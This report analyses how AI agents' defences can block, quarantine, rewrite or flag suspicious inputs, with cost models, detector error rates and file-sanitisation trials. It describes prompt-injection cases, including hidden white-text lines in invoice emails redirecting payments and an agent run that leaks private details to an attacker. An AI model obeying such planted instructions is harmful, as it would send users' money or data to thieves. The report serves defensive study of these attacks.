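# Block, quarantine or rewrite: how AI agents should handle suspicious inputs

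## Three responses to a suspicious input

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps by calling tools such as a browser, a mailbox or a command line. Tool output is whatever a tool returns, such as a web page, a file or a list of search results, and the agent reads it before choosing its next step. Much of that text comes from people the user has never met. Prompt injection is text planted in content an AI system reads, meant to make it follow an attacker's instructions.

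A defence can block, quarantine or rewrite a suspicious input. Blocking rejects the input, so the agent never receives it. Quarantining holds the input, unread by the agent, until a person or a second check releases or rejects it. Rewriting changes the input into a form thought to be safe and delivers that version. It can be either sanitisation, which removes the suspect parts and leaves the rest unchanged, or conversion, which puts the content into a simpler format or fixed fields, whether or not anything looked suspicious. A defence can also deliver the input unchanged with a warning that it may be hostile.

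Payment requests are an obvious target. Fortune (2024) reported in August 2024 that the security researcher Michael Bargury had shown how an attacker could email a company their own bank details under a trusted firm's name and have Microsoft's Copilot assistant pass them on to an employee who asked for that firm's account. Zenity Labs has since described the attack's entry in MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques used against AI systems. Criminals have since tried similar attacks. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes a campaign that the email security company Sublime Security observed on 22 October 2026. The attackers sent fake invoices for around $88,000, mostly to financial controllers, and hid a further message for any email-reading agent in white one-pixel type. Earlier that month, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino,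 2026) reported that the security firm Barracuda had found phishing emails built to manipulate both people and AI assistants.

### The invoice example

Suppose a company's agent can read the office mailbox and make bank transfers, and an employee asks it to pay this month's invoice from a printing firm. The firm's email contains the real invoice, for €1,200, with the printer's account number. Someone who broke into the printer's mail system has added a line in white text on a white background, stating that the printer has changed banks and that any assistant handling this invoice should pay a different account. Without a defence, the agent receives both the invoice and the hidden line, and may pay the thief.

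If the defence blocks the email, the agent receives either nothing or a placeholder. Pydantic's *Prompt Injection Defender*, an add-on for a framework for building agents, can replace an entire risky tool result with a short notice, and the agent then carries on without the result. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of simulated banking, travel and office tasks, tested a harsher version in which a detection aborts the agent's run. Both versions stop the theft but leave the printer unpaid, and people find out why only if the notice reaches someone. Blocking also allows sabotage, because an attacker who only wants to delay the payment can add any line suspicious enough to trigger the defence.

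Quarantine also keeps the email from the agent, but the task waits and may still be completed. *MC1422060* (2026), a Microsoft notice to administrators, describes a filter for company mail that classes an email with a detected prompt injection as high-confidence phishing and holds it before any AI workflow can process it. In the printer's email, the invoice and the planted line are in the same message, so a reviewer has to release or reject them together. A careful reviewer might pay the invoice by hand or ask the printer for a clean copy, but would first have to notice the planted line, which is in white type to hide it from people.

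In principle, sanitisation gives the best result. The defence removes the planted line, the agent receives the real invoice, and the printer gets paid on time. But the defence has to remove the right text. If it deletes the genuine account number along with the false one, nobody can pay the invoice. It might also delete the words about changing banks but leave the new account number, so the agent has two accounts to choose from.

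With conversion, the agent never sees the email's prose. It receives a short record with fields for the supplier, invoice number, amount, due date and account. The record has no field for the planted command, so the command doesn't reach the agent, but a planted value still can. If whatever fills in the record takes the account number from the white line, the agent receives a well-formed record with the thief's account in it. Debenedetti and colleagues point out that designs that pass only restricted results to the main agent remain exposed when the injection aims just to alter the result, as when text in a hotel listing gets that hotel recommended every time. Bargury's demonstration was much the same, since the email contained a false fact that would fit in a field.

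A warning leaves the email unchanged. The agent receives the invoice, the planted line and a notice, and the outcome depends on how well the underlying model keeps to the user's request. In some products, "warn" means something weaker. The "warn" setting in *PromptInjectionDetector*, a component of the agent-building framework Mastra, logs a warning and lets the message through, so the developer may see the warning but the agent does not.

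The ranking of these responses changes when the email is honest and the suspicion mistaken. Blocking then leaves a legitimate invoice unpaid, and quarantine delays payment. Sanitisation may do no harm if the deleted words did not matter, and a warning may do no harm if the agent pays anyway. Conversion treats the honest email like any other and drops whatever the fields leave out, such as a note that half the order is still to come and the customer should pay only half for now.

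### Detector and response

A detector is a rule or model that judges whether an input is suspicious. It produces a flag, sometimes with a score, and a separate decision determines what happens to the flagged input. In Mastra's component, for example, the developer sets a confidence threshold for the detector and then picks one of four strategies: block, warn, filter or rewrite. Changing the strategy doesn't affect the detector's accuracy, but it changes the consequences of a wrong flag. By default, Pydantic lets flagged results pass unchanged and records the verdict, and the developer must switch on blocking.

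Product language tends to blur the difference between blocking and quarantine. Microsoft's notice describes a feature that "detects and blocks" malicious content, but then describes a quarantine from which mail can be released. In a guide to securing applications built on language models, Red Hat writes that guardrails can "block, redact, rewrite, route, or require confirmation". Whatever a setting is called, the important thing is what the agent receives.

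Some responses need no detector. Conversion is the clearest case. Its counterpart for files, content disarm and reconstruction (CDR), rebuilds a file from permitted parts only, without first deciding whether it is malicious. Blocking can work this way too. Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Defender for Office 365 Blocks Prompt Injections* (2026) contrasts Microsoft's new mail filter with a separate policy that stops Copilot from using external email when it answers a user. Because that policy applies to all external email, it cannot miss an injection there, but it would also stop the agent in the example from reading any supplier's invoice.

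Other designs do not clearly separate detection from response. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, tested a sanitiser that treats every tool output as possibly hostile. A language model receives the user's task and the output, and returns the output with any suspected injection removed, so detection and removal happen in one step. The model can still leave in something harmful or remove something the agent needed.

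### Why language has no clean line between data and instructions

Older software had a similar problem and largely solved it. Programs query databases in a language called SQL. Suppose a web page asks for a supplier's name and the program behind it pastes whatever the visitor types into a query. If a visitor types a quotation mark followed by a command, the database treats the quotation mark as the end of the name and runs the command. Parameterised queries prevent this. The program sends the query with a placeholder and supplies the name separately. The database has already parsed the command when the name arrives, so nothing in the name can change it. HTML, the markup language of web pages, allows a comparable fix. A program can replace each less-than sign in a visitor's text with a code, which the browser displays as a less-than sign instead of treating it as the start of a tag.

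Both remedies depend on a formal grammar, a fixed set of rules that determines which characters can begin a command. A language model has no equivalent. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C explains that a model only predicts the next token (a word or fragment of a word) from all the text so far. It receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the email as one sequence. Detectors, training that favours trusted instructions and markers around untrusted text all help, but David C argues that they impose a distinction between instructions and data that the underlying technology does not make, and concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete remedy like the one for SQL injection. Blocking known bad phrases works especially poorly, because an attacker can reword an instruction endlessly.

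Geng, Wang and colleagues (2025) based their defence in *PISanitizer* on sanitisation in web security, where a program removes or encodes dangerous characters by rule. They note that sanitising ordinary text requires understanding what the text is meant to do.

The invoice makes this harder because a genuine invoice is itself an instruction. Bhagwatkar and colleagues reproduce a bill from one of AgentDojo's banking tasks that contains the words "Please pay the amount by sending a bank transfer to the following account". The user wants the agent to act on that sentence. A filter that deleted every imperative would delete the payment instruction too, so the test has to be whether the user's request covers the instruction and whether the supplier really wrote it. It is often impossible to tell who wrote it from the text alone. The company's record of the printer's usual account number would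 settle the question, but that record is not in the email.

### Five measures, with a small count

Two of the usual measures describe the detector and three describe the agent with its defence in place. In an invented example, the company's agent receives 250 invoices, each with a request to pay it. 200 are harmless and 50 carry a planted line. The defence blocks every invoice the detector flags.

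| Measure | Definition | Count | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | Share of harmless items wrongly flagged | 6 of 200 | 3% |
| Miss rate | Share of harmful items let through | 4 of 50 | 8% |
| Attack success rate | Share of attempted attacks in which the agent does what the attacker wanted | 3 of 50 | 6% |
| Benign utility | Share of user tasks completed when there is no attack | 180 of 200 | 90% |
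| Utility under attack | Share of user tasks completed when an attack is present | 1 of 50 | 2% |

The detector missed four planted lines. The agent paid the thief in three of those cases and the printer in one, so the attack success rate is lower than the miss rate. Among the harmless invoices, six went unpaid because of the block and another 14 because of the agent's own mistakes.

Suppose the defence keeps the same detector but sanitises flagged inputs instead of blocking them, and that it cleanly removes 40 of the 46 planted lines it flags. In four other cases it also removes the printer's account number, and in the last two it leaves enough of the planted line for the agent to pay the thief. The miss rate is still 8%, but utility under attack rises from 2% to 82% and the attack success rate rises from 6% to 10%. The company now pays most of its bills on time but loses money in two more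 cases. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much late payments and thefts cost the company, which none of the five measures includes.

A low attack success rate can therefore hide lost utility and weakness to new attacks. *AutoDojo* (2026), which generates new attacks to test defences, reports an example with the model DeepSeek-v4-Pro. Adding a detector called PIGuard cut the success rate of a fixed set of attacks from under 10% to zero, but it also cut benign utility from 89.5% to 54.4%. Attacks generated against the defended agent still succeeded 8.2% of the time, more often than the fixed attacks had against the agent with no defence.

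An attack success rate depends on the attacker as well as the defence, including how many tries the attacker gets. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), a report on a model designed to run on a user's own device, covers 949 scenarios in which another AI model gets up to six attempts at an injection, rewriting it after each failure. A success rate from that test is not comparable with one from a test that allows a single fixed message.

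An attack can succeed even when the agent completes the user's task. In the run that Bhagwatkar and colleagues print from their corrected version of the AgentDojo task, the agent reads the bill, sends the attacker a transfer of 0.01 with private details in the subject line, and then correctly pays the bill of 98.70. They count such a run as a completed task when measuring utility under attack. Debenedetti and colleagues defined the measure more strictly, requiring a correct solution "without any adversarial side effects", and the run fails by that wording. Low utility in the original benchmark was partly a result of the test's design, because the injection overwrote the bill and left the agent with nothing to pay.

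### Terms and limits

In this report, "quarantine" means only holding an item until someone or something releases or rejects it. Other writing about AI sometimes uses the word for confining a model. Red Hat uses "quarantined LLM" for a language model that turns untrusted text into fixed fields and has no access to tools, and Bhagwatkar and colleagues use "quarantined agents" in a similar sense. In these designs, the text goes straight to the confined model without being held for review. This report uses the term "isolated model" for a model that reads untrusted text but has no tools and can return only restricted output, and groups it with rewriting.

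This report is about inputs on their way to an agent, but many systems also check what the agent is about to do. OpenAI's guardrails documentation describes both kinds of check. One examines what a tool has returned before the agent uses it. The other examines the tool calls the agent proposes. For example, if a user asks about the weather in Tokyo and the agent also tries to wire $1,000 to an unknown recipient, the check stops the transfer. In the invoice example, such a check could catch the payment to the thief even if every defence on the email had failed. This report draws on action checks for evidence about responses and about human reviewers, including approval fatigue, the tendency to approve requests less carefully as they pile up.

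## What each response costs in theory

The best response to a flagged input depends on how likely the flag is to be right and how much harm each kind of mistake would do. A simple model can use both to estimate the expected harm of letting the input pass, blocking it, quarantining it or rewriting it. Adding a warning is a variant of letting the input pass, and the warning may make an attack less likely to work.

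### How often a flag is right

In an invented case, an agent receives 10,000 inputs, of which 10 are hostile. Its detector catches 90% of hostile inputs and has a false positive rate of 1%, so it flags 9 of the 10 hostile inputs and about 100 of the 9,990 harmless ones. Only about 8% of the flagged inputs are hostile.

Most people would expect a better result from such a detector because they judge a flag by the detector's accuracy and forget the base rate, the share of all inputs that are hostile. This mistake is called the base-rate fallacy. Stefan Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied the idea to software that watches computer systems for break-ins. Axelsson imagined a small installation that logs a million audit records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which leaves traces in about ten records. Even if the software caught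 every intrusion, its false alarm rate would have to be about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be true. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be true. The detection rate mattered much less. At the stricter false alarm rate, catching 70% of intrusions instead of all of them lowered the share of true alarms only from 66% to 58%. Axelsson acknowledged that the base rates were subjective.

The invented detector behaves the same way. If it caught all ten hostile inputs, 9% of its flags would be correct instead of 8%. If it still caught nine but had a false positive rate of 0.1%, 47% of its flags would be correct.

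In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured a base rate for web pages. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of injections, then checked the matches with a partly manual process. They confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about 8 per million. At that rate, the invented detector would be right about once in 1,400 flags. Their keyword search was right about almost half of the 20,350 matching pages, because it matched fewer than ten harmless pages per million. But it missed any injection that didn't use those phrases, so 8 per million is a minimum.

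The figure also covers the web at large, while an agent reads particular pages and attackers choose particular targets. A financial controller's mailbox presumably has a much higher base rate than a random web page. The rate also depends on what counts as hostile. In work it described in April 2026, Google searched a public web archive for injections and found that most of the initial matches were harmless text, such as research papers and security articles about prompt injection. Many of the real injections were pranks or attempts to keep AI agents off a site.

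### A price for each response

Let *p* be the chance that a flagged input is hostile, *L* the loss from a successful attack and *C* the loss from going without a harmless input. The expected loss from a response is its loss when the input is hostile, multiplied by *p*, plus its loss when the input is harmless, multiplied by 1 − *p*.

Passing the input causes no loss if it is harmless and a loss of *L* if it is hostile, so the expected loss is *pL*. This assumes that the agent obeys every injection it reads. If the agent resists half of them, *L* is half as large.

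Blocking an input costs nothing if it is hostile and *C* if it is harmless, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*C*.

Quarantine always costs *R*, which covers the review and the delay. The reviewer releases a share *m* of the hostile inputs and wrongly rejects a share *f* of the harmless ones, so the expected cost is *R* + *pmL* + (1 − *p*)*fC*.

Rewriting lets a share *r* of attacks survive and removes a share *u* of the usefulness of harmless inputs. Its expected cost is *prL* + (1 − *p*)*uC*.

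Suppose *L* is 100 and *C* is 1, so a successful attack does as much damage as losing 100 harmless inputs. Let *R* be 0.5, *f* 0.05 and *u* 0.1. If an ordinary email is worth €10 to the company, a successful attack costs €1,000 and a review costs €5. The table shows the cost per flagged input, using the 8% chance from the invented case. The last column shows that cost if losing a harmless input is ten times as expensive.

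| Response | Cost when *C* = 1 | Cost when *C* = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | 8.26 | 8.26 |
| Block | 0.92 | 9.17 |
| Quarantine, reviewer misses 20% of attacks | 2.20 | 2.61 |
| Quarantine, reviewer misses 5% | 0.96 | 1.37 |
| Rewrite, 20% of attacks survive | 1.74 | 2.57 |
| Rewrite, 5% survive | 0.50 | 1.33 |

With *C* at 1, a good rewriter has the lowest cost, while a poor one costs almost twice as much as blocking. Quarantine with a careful reviewer costs about the same as blocking. With *C* at 10, blocking has the highest cost of any response, including letting every flagged input through, and the weaker reviewer and weaker rewriter both compare well.

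Blocking and passing are the only responses whose formulas include just one kind of loss. The formula for blocking leaves out *L*, the loss from a successful attack, so blocking costs 0.92 per flagged input whether *L* is 100 or 10,000. At 10,000, the better rewriter costs 41 per flagged input and the better reviewer 42. A company that fears a very large loss it cannot estimate therefore has a reason to block, provided that losing harmless inputs costs it little.

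No response to a flag helps with the hostile input that the detector missed. In the invented case, if the agent obeys that input, the loss is 100, the same as the total loss from blocking harmless inputs.

### Break-even points

Passing and blocking cost the same when *pL* = (1 − *p*)*C*, or *p* = *C* / (*C* + *L*). With *L* at 100 and *C* at 1, this break-even value is 1/101, just under 1%. Blocking costs less whenever *p* is higher, so the company should block on a flag that is wrong 92% of the time, since *p* is then 8%.

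This is an instance of the general rule, shown in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001), that the best action is the one with the lowest expected cost, even if it would be wrong in the more probable case. For example, a bank can sensibly refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026) applies the same threshold to documents that a language model retrieves before answering a question. It gives the threshold as 1 / (1 + harm ratio), where the harm ratio corresponds to *L* divided by *C*.

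The break-even point can also be stated as a base rate, which is easier to compare with observed rates. *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems* (Ulvila and Gaffney, 2003) does this for an intrusion detector, assuming that a missed intrusion costs 500 times as much as a false alarm. The detector's alarms are useful only if between about 7 in 100 million and 0.71% of attempts to use the system are intrusions. Below that range, the administrator should ignore every alarm, and above it, the administrator should treat every attempt as an intrusion, whatever the detector reports.

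For the invented detector, if an attack does 100 times as much harm as a lost input, the lower limit is one hostile input in about 9,000 and the upper limit is about 9%. The example's rate of one in 1,000 falls between them. The rate that Khodayari and colleagues measured is far below the lower limit, so an agent that read random web pages would do better to ignore this detector than to block the pages it flags, unless an attack did almost 1,400 times as much harm as a lost page.

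With a perfect reviewer, quarantine would cost only *R*, so it would beat passing when *p* is above *R*/*L*, or 0.5%, and beat blocking when *p* is below 1 − *R*/*C*, or 50%. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derived the comparison with passing for a language model that can either act on its own prediction or hand the decision to a person. Under their rule, which assumes the person's answer is correct, the model should hand over the decision when its chance of being wrong exceeds the cost of the person's labour divided by the cost of an error. If an error costs four times as much as the labour, the model should act only when it is at least 75% sure.

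Real reviewers make mistakes, which quickly narrows the range of *p* over which quarantine costs the least of the three responses. If the reviewer misses 5% of attacks and wrongly rejects 5% of harmless inputs, that range is about 0.6% to 7.6%. If the reviewer misses 20% of attacks, the upper limit falls to about 2%. Quarantine therefore suits flags that are probably wrong but too risky to ignore. Once a flag is fairly likely to be right, letting a fallible person release the input costs more than it saves. In the invented case, quarantine costs less than blocking only if the reviewer misses fewer than 4.5% of attacks. Even if reviews were free, the limit would be only about 10.5%.

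Other models of the same decision give similar results. Under the rule in *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026), a junior agent has more reason to escalate a task to a senior agent when the senior agent is more reliable, errors do more harm and escalation takes fewer resources. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* starts from the premise that few users are hackers, which makes acting on every signal expensive. Ignoring signals makes the detector useless, so the paper proposes policies with a waiting time.

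Rewriting is better than blocking when *r* is below (1 − *p*)(1 − *u*)*C* / *pL*. In the invented case, this requires that fewer than 10% of attacks survive rewriting. The usefulness of the rewritten text matters much less. If rewriting destroyed 30% of a harmless input's usefulness instead of 10%, the limit would fall only to about 8%.

### Rewriting the inputs that nobody flagged

Rewriting needs no detector, so a company could also rewrite the 9,891 inputs that the detector did not flag, only one of which is hostile. Letting them all pass does 100 units of harm. The better rewriter would prevent 95 of those units but, if it made harmless inputs 10% less useful, would do 989 units of harm to them. Rewriting these inputs is worthwhile only if it reduces the usefulness of the harmless ones by less than about 1%.

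Few changes to an email lose so little of its value. If dropping the note that half an order is still to come made the email worthless, the loss would equal the total allowed for that email and about 100 others. But converting an email to fixed fields might lose almost nothing useful to an agent that needs only an invoice number, an amount and a date.

The detector makes the limit this strict. Without one, all ten hostile inputs would get through, and passing everything would lead to a loss of 1,000. Rewriting everything would then be worthwhile if it reduced usefulness by less than about 9.5%. So a company gains much less from rewriting every input if it already has a detector that actually catches 90% of attacks.

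### False positives over a whole run

An agent may read dozens of inputs in a single task. A detector with a 1% false positive rate has a 99% chance of passing each harmless input. If its errors are independent, it has a 60.5% chance (0.99^50) of passing 50 harmless inputs in a row. In the other 39.5% of cases, it wrongly flags at least one.

If a detector has a 3% false positive rate and its errors are independent, the chance that it wrongly flags at least one of 50 harmless inputs is 78%. Keeping that chance below 5% requires a false positive rate of about 0.1%. *PromptShield* (2025) reported that PromptGuard, an early detector, caught 22.8% of attacks at a false positive rate of about 3%, and described it as doubtful that any provider would want to deploy a detector that blocked 3% of harmless use.

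The harm from wrongful flags depends on what a flag does to the run. If it ends the run, 39.5% of harmless runs fail. If the agent only has to repeat one of its 50 steps, the average run has half a wrongful flag and loses about 1% of its work, roughly 40 times less than when flags end the run. In the formulas, a flag that ends the run raises *C* from the value of one input to the value of everything the run would have achieved. In the invented case, blocking does more harm than passing once *C* exceeds about 9, so aborting a valuable run on every flag could do more harm than the attacks it prevents.

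A retry helps only if the agent can do something different. Liu (2026) found in *Passing the Test You Trained On* that the detector PIGuard gave the tool output "Password updated." the highest possible score for an injection. Calling the tool again would return the same message, which would get the same score. *OSGuard* (2026) checks proposed actions and gives the agent a reason with each block. The agent can then propose something else, and the run fails only when the agent has used up its attempts.

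Measurements from a coding agent suggest that the actual loss of useful work can lie between the two extremes. *AgentGuard* (2026) added a guard to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and counted wrongful refusals in 58 of 300 cases, or 19.3%. The completion rate for benign tasks fell by less, from 49% to 42%. The agent may have been going to fail some of the refused tasks anyway, and it may have worked around other refusals.

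### Where the assumptions fail

The 39.5% figure assumes that errors are independent, which can be checked against Liu's data. Liu replayed the correct tool calls for 97 AgentDojo tasks without any attack, ran detectors on the 339 harmless outputs and counted a task as lost if any of its outputs was flagged. ProtectAI's first detector flagged 3.5% of outputs and stopped 12.4% of tasks. Independent errors would have stopped about 12% of tasks, given an average of 3.5 outputs per task, so the simple calculation works well here.

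Detectors with similar false alarm rates can stop very different shares of tasks. ProtectAI's second version flagged 30.1% of outputs and stopped 69.1% of tasks. Meta's Prompt Guard 1 flagged slightly more outputs, 31.9%, but stopped only 53.6% of the same tasks, so its false alarms must have clustered in fewer tasks. In *PIDS-Bench* (2026), the harmless texts that detectors wrongly flagged often used the vocabulary of security documents but contained no override instruction. The paper suggests a possible reason for the clustering, which it did not test directly: the detectors had learned to associate such words with attacks. If so, an agent that handles security manuals could trip the detector on most runs, while one that handles printing invoices almost never would, and their average rate would be wrong for both. A faulty rule can also wrongly flag the same harmless input on thousands of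 machines at once.

The detector and the rewriter may also fail on the same attacks, since an injection subtle enough to escape the detector may be harder than average to remove. If half of the unflagged attacks survived rewriting, the largest loss of usefulness at which rewriting all unflagged inputs is still worthwhile would fall from about 1% to 0.5%.

Reviewers' errors depend on how much they review. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who catches everything up to a fixed number of items and then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further item, down to a minimum of 20%. If such a reviewer had a capacity of 50 and received all 109 flagged inputs in one sitting, the average miss rate would be about 29% and quarantine would cost about 2.9 per input. Turan assumed this decline and did not measure it in people, but the example shows why *m*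 cannot be treated as fixed when changing the detector's threshold also changes the reviewer's workload.

The model also needs a value for *p*, which a detector's score does not provide. Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, set the thresholds of three detectors to give 1% false positives on one set of ordinary prompts, then kept them fixed across different types of attack. The miss rate ranged from 1% to 97%, and the missed attacks had an average score within 0.01 of the value for certainly harmless. If the invented detector missed 97% of attacks, only 0.3% of the inputs it flagged would be attacks. That is below the 1% break-even point, so blocking flagged inputs would do more harm than it prevented.

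A company can estimate *p* better by having someone check a sample of its own flagged inputs, though the estimate will go out of date. Google found 32% more malicious injections in its February 2026 web scan than in its November 2025 scan. A better estimate also does not always change decisions. When Kumar and Sahaym tested a threshold based on costs, it changed no decisions in 12 of 26 test conditions. They explain that attacks in many benchmarks have such obvious markers that detectors score almost every document near zero or one, so any threshold in between gives the same result.

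Attackers adapt to defences, so *r* and the detection rate are unstable. Biswas used an automatic rewriter to turn real injections into harmless-looking prose, which pushed the detectors' miss rates close to 100%. An attacker who finds a wording that survives a company's rewriter can send it repeatedly, and the 5% survival rate from a test would then be a poor predictor of whether the next attack succeeds. Attackers may also exploit the defence itself. The threat model in Kumar and Sahaym includes adversaries who want harmless documents blocked. Someone could also flood a reviewer with suspicious but harmless inputs to get one hostile input approved.

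A successful defence can itself lower *p*. If blocking makes attacks unprofitable, attackers may leave, and blocking will then look wasteful in the company's own records, even though removing it could bring the attackers back.

The last assumption is that all losses fit on one scale and start from the same baseline. Elkan criticised a widely used set of credit data for getting the baseline wrong. It assigned no cost to refusing a customer who would default and a cost of 1 to refusing one who would repay, but the bank's cash position is the same after either refusal. The block formula above can be wrong in the same way. Blocking the printer's email leaves a real invoice unpaid, so the cost is *C* even though the email is hostile. If every hostile input were like this, blocking would cost 1 per flagged input instead of 0.92. The difference is small at this value of *p*, but if half the flags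 were right, the true cost would be double what the formula gives.

Choosing a scale for comparing losses is harder when one is a late payment and the other is a leak of customers' medical records. Turan weighted letting a forbidden action through 50 times as heavily as a false alarm, and the policy with the lowest total loss was to send almost everything to a person. Turan notes that a less extreme ratio would have changed this result.

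Some choices need only a rough estimate of how much harm an attack does. In the invented case, blocking is better than passing whenever an attack does more harm than losing about 11 inputs, and a company can be sure that a leak of medical records is worse than that without estimating the harm exactly. Choosing between blocking and rewriting requires a more precise estimate. If 5% of attacks survive rewriting, then rewriting is better than blocking only when an attack does less harm than losing about 200 inputs.

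## What file sanitisation systems removed and broke

The case for rewriting depends on what share of attacks survive it and how much usefulness harmless inputs lose. There is a longer record of both for files than for text written for AI agents. Companies and governments have put email attachments and downloads through content disarm and reconstruction (CDR) for years, and vendors, test laboratories and a US government agency have published results. Most headline figures are above 90%, but they measure different things and cover damage to harmless files much less thoroughly than the removal of threats.

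### How CDR works

Suppose the printing firm sends its invoice as a Word document containing a macro, a small program stored inside the file. The CDR system first identifies the file's type by examining its content, including the "magic bytes" that mark the format, because anyone can change a file's extension. SecureIQLab's *2024 Content Disarm and Reconstruction (CDR) Validation Report* (2024) warns of confusion if a program processed a bitmap image as an Excel file. Some files, known as polyglots, are valid in more than one format. Belkind and Dubin (2023) describe a related attack, in which someone uploads an image containing code in the web language PHP to a social media site and gains access to its servers.

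The system then parses the file, separating its text, images, links, macros and metadata (details such as the author and title). If it finds another file inside, it has to open that one too. According to Glasswall's *Content management*, a manual for one CDR product, the software follows up to nine levels of nested files in newer Office documents and rejects any document with more.

Next, the system applies a policy to each kind of element. Glasswall's manual lists three settings that an administrator can choose. "Allow" keeps the element, "sanitise" removes only that element, and "disallow" rejects the whole file. A company can therefore rewrite documents that contain macros but block PDFs that contain JavaScript. Finally, the system writes a new file from the remaining parts and delivers it.

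Some designs check the new file before delivery. Tutin, writing for Glasswall, describes a pattern from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre called "transform and verify". In Glasswall's version, software transforms the data and a separate programmable chip verifies the result. The Centre recommends turning complex formats into simple ones so that a second component can verify the result.

Because none of these steps depends on recognising an attack, CDR helps most when the attack is new. The security site decalage.info describes a flaw in Adobe's Flash Player that Adobe patched on 10 June 2010. PDFs could contain Flash, and Adobe's PDF reader had its own copy of the player, which Adobe patched only on 29 June. A CDR system that removed all Flash from PDFs would have protected users during those 19 days, even if it had no information about the flaw.

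### Flattening, stripping and rebuilding

Products sold as CDR do quite different things to a file. *A Complete Guide to Content Disarm and Reconstruction (CDR)*, by the vendor Votiro, distinguishes three types. Flattening turns the file into a plain PDF, which is safe but no longer functional. For example, a flattened spreadsheet still shows its totals, but nobody can change a figure and recalculate them. Stripping removes active content, such as macros, and leaves the rest of the file. Rebuilding aims to produce a clean file that still works like the original.

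Rebuilding a file is stricter than stripping it because nothing is carried over by default. *ImSan*, a small tool described in *On the Abuse and Detection of Polyglot Files* (2024), loads an image into a standard image library and writes only what the library displays to a new file, without metadata. This leaves out code hidden before the image, after it or in a comment area, even if the trick is new. A stripping tool would have to know about each hiding place. *ImSan* works only on the 21 formats that the library can both read and write.

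In the terms used so far, flattening is conversion and stripping is sanitisation. Rebuilding keeps the original format, as sanitisation does, but treats every file the same way, as conversion does.

Forcepoint, another vendor, says its product extracts the business information from a file and builds new data to deliver. *Forcepoint Zero Trust Content Disarm and Reconstruction (ZTCDR)*, its entry in the UK government's Digital Marketplace supplier catalogue, lists "No false positives" as a feature. This is true only because the product doesn't judge whether files are harmful. If it removes a harmless macro, whoever needed that macro still loses it. In the cost model, that loss counts as reduced usefulness rather than a wrong flag.

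### The CISA pilots

The largest published trials are two pilots by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which Olga Livingston and Thomas Ruoff of CISA presented at the RSA security conference in 2023. TechTarget's *CISA aims to reduce email threats with serial CDR prototype* (2023) reported on their talk. CISA's platform scored email attachments for "risk content", passed them through CDR and scored them again. The scores came from commercial tools for static analysis, which examines a file without running it, and dynamic analysis, which opens the file in a sealed test environment and watches what happens. The CDR stage used three products, from Glasswall, OPSWAT and PuriFile, each processing the previous one's output.

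The 2019 pilot, with the Department of Homeland Security and the research organisation MITRE, covered more than 28,000 files and reduced risk content by 93%. In the 2021 pilot, which used university mail, the platform found risk indicators in 6% of students' files and 7.9% of employees' files, and CDR reduced risk content by 98%.

The abstract for the conference talk instead gives a range of 74% to 98%. Avigdor's *Insights from CISA's Study on CDR* reports a 98% reduction in static analysis but only 52% to 74% in dynamic analysis, depending on the file type. Sasa Software's *New study from CISA* also ties the 98% figure to static analysis. The abstract therefore seems to combine the static result with the best dynamic result, leaving out the file types that did worse. Avigdor's employer, Votiro, and Sasa Software both sell CDR products, so they had little reason to publicise the lower figures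 unless CISA had presented them.

Static analysis may overstate CDR's effectiveness. A static tool can raise a file's score because the file contains a macro, and CDR removes macros by policy, so the score falls whether or not the macro was harmful. Dynamic analysis, which opens the file in a test environment, is closer to what a company cares about, but it can also miss an attack that waits for a particular user or date.

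All these figures are changes in a risk score and don't show how many infections CDR prevented, although Livingston presented less ransomware as one of its main benefits. To measure infections, CISA would have had to compare users who received rebuilt files with users who received the originals over time. According to Avigdor, the 2021 test used an exported mailbox instead of live mail so that the files stayed the same throughout.

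A cost model based on these results would depend heavily on which score it used. In the invented case from the previous section, rewriting was better than blocking only if fewer than 10% of attacks survived. If the scores counted attacks, the static result would mean that 2% survived and the company should rewrite, while the dynamic results would mean that 26% to 48% survived and it should block. Neither score is a count of attacks, so the pilots can't show which choice is right.

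A company that blocked every file with a risk indicator would have stopped about one in 17 of the students' files and one in 13 of the employees'. Many of those files were presumably harmless, and most people would not put up with that much blocking for long.

Ruoff said that CDR products were highly effective alone but "really, really effective" in series. Avigdor doubts that the series was necessary, since a mature product should produce a safe file the first time. Votiro sells a single product, so it has an interest in that answer, but the point is reasonable, because a second product can remove a lot only if the first left a lot behind. The result for the series is weak evidence about any one product, because three products that each independently removed only 73% of risk content would together remove 98%.

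### Perfect scores in the laboratory

Three laboratories have tested OPSWAT's Deep CDR, and all three gave it 100%. SE Labs' *Content Disarm and Reconstruction (CDR)* (2023) describes a test in October 2023 in which testers hid threats in common types of file, such as office documents, web pages and archives. The malware would have given the testers remote access to the victim's computer if someone had opened the file. According to OPSWAT (2024), "Protection Accuracy" measured whether the product eliminated the threat, and "Legitimate Accuracy" measured whether it preserved the useful components.

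SecureIQLab tested macros, exploits, embedded objects, polyglots and deeply nested files, and reported 100% in every category that applied. It also reported that 100% of files were usable afterwards, but it didn't give the number of files or define "usable". The missing definition makes it hard to interpret the 100% usability reported for zip bombs, malicious archives that expand until they exhaust a computer's memory or disk. The results for benign files cover PDFs, two versions of Word, one of Excel and nested files, but not PowerPoint presentations or images.

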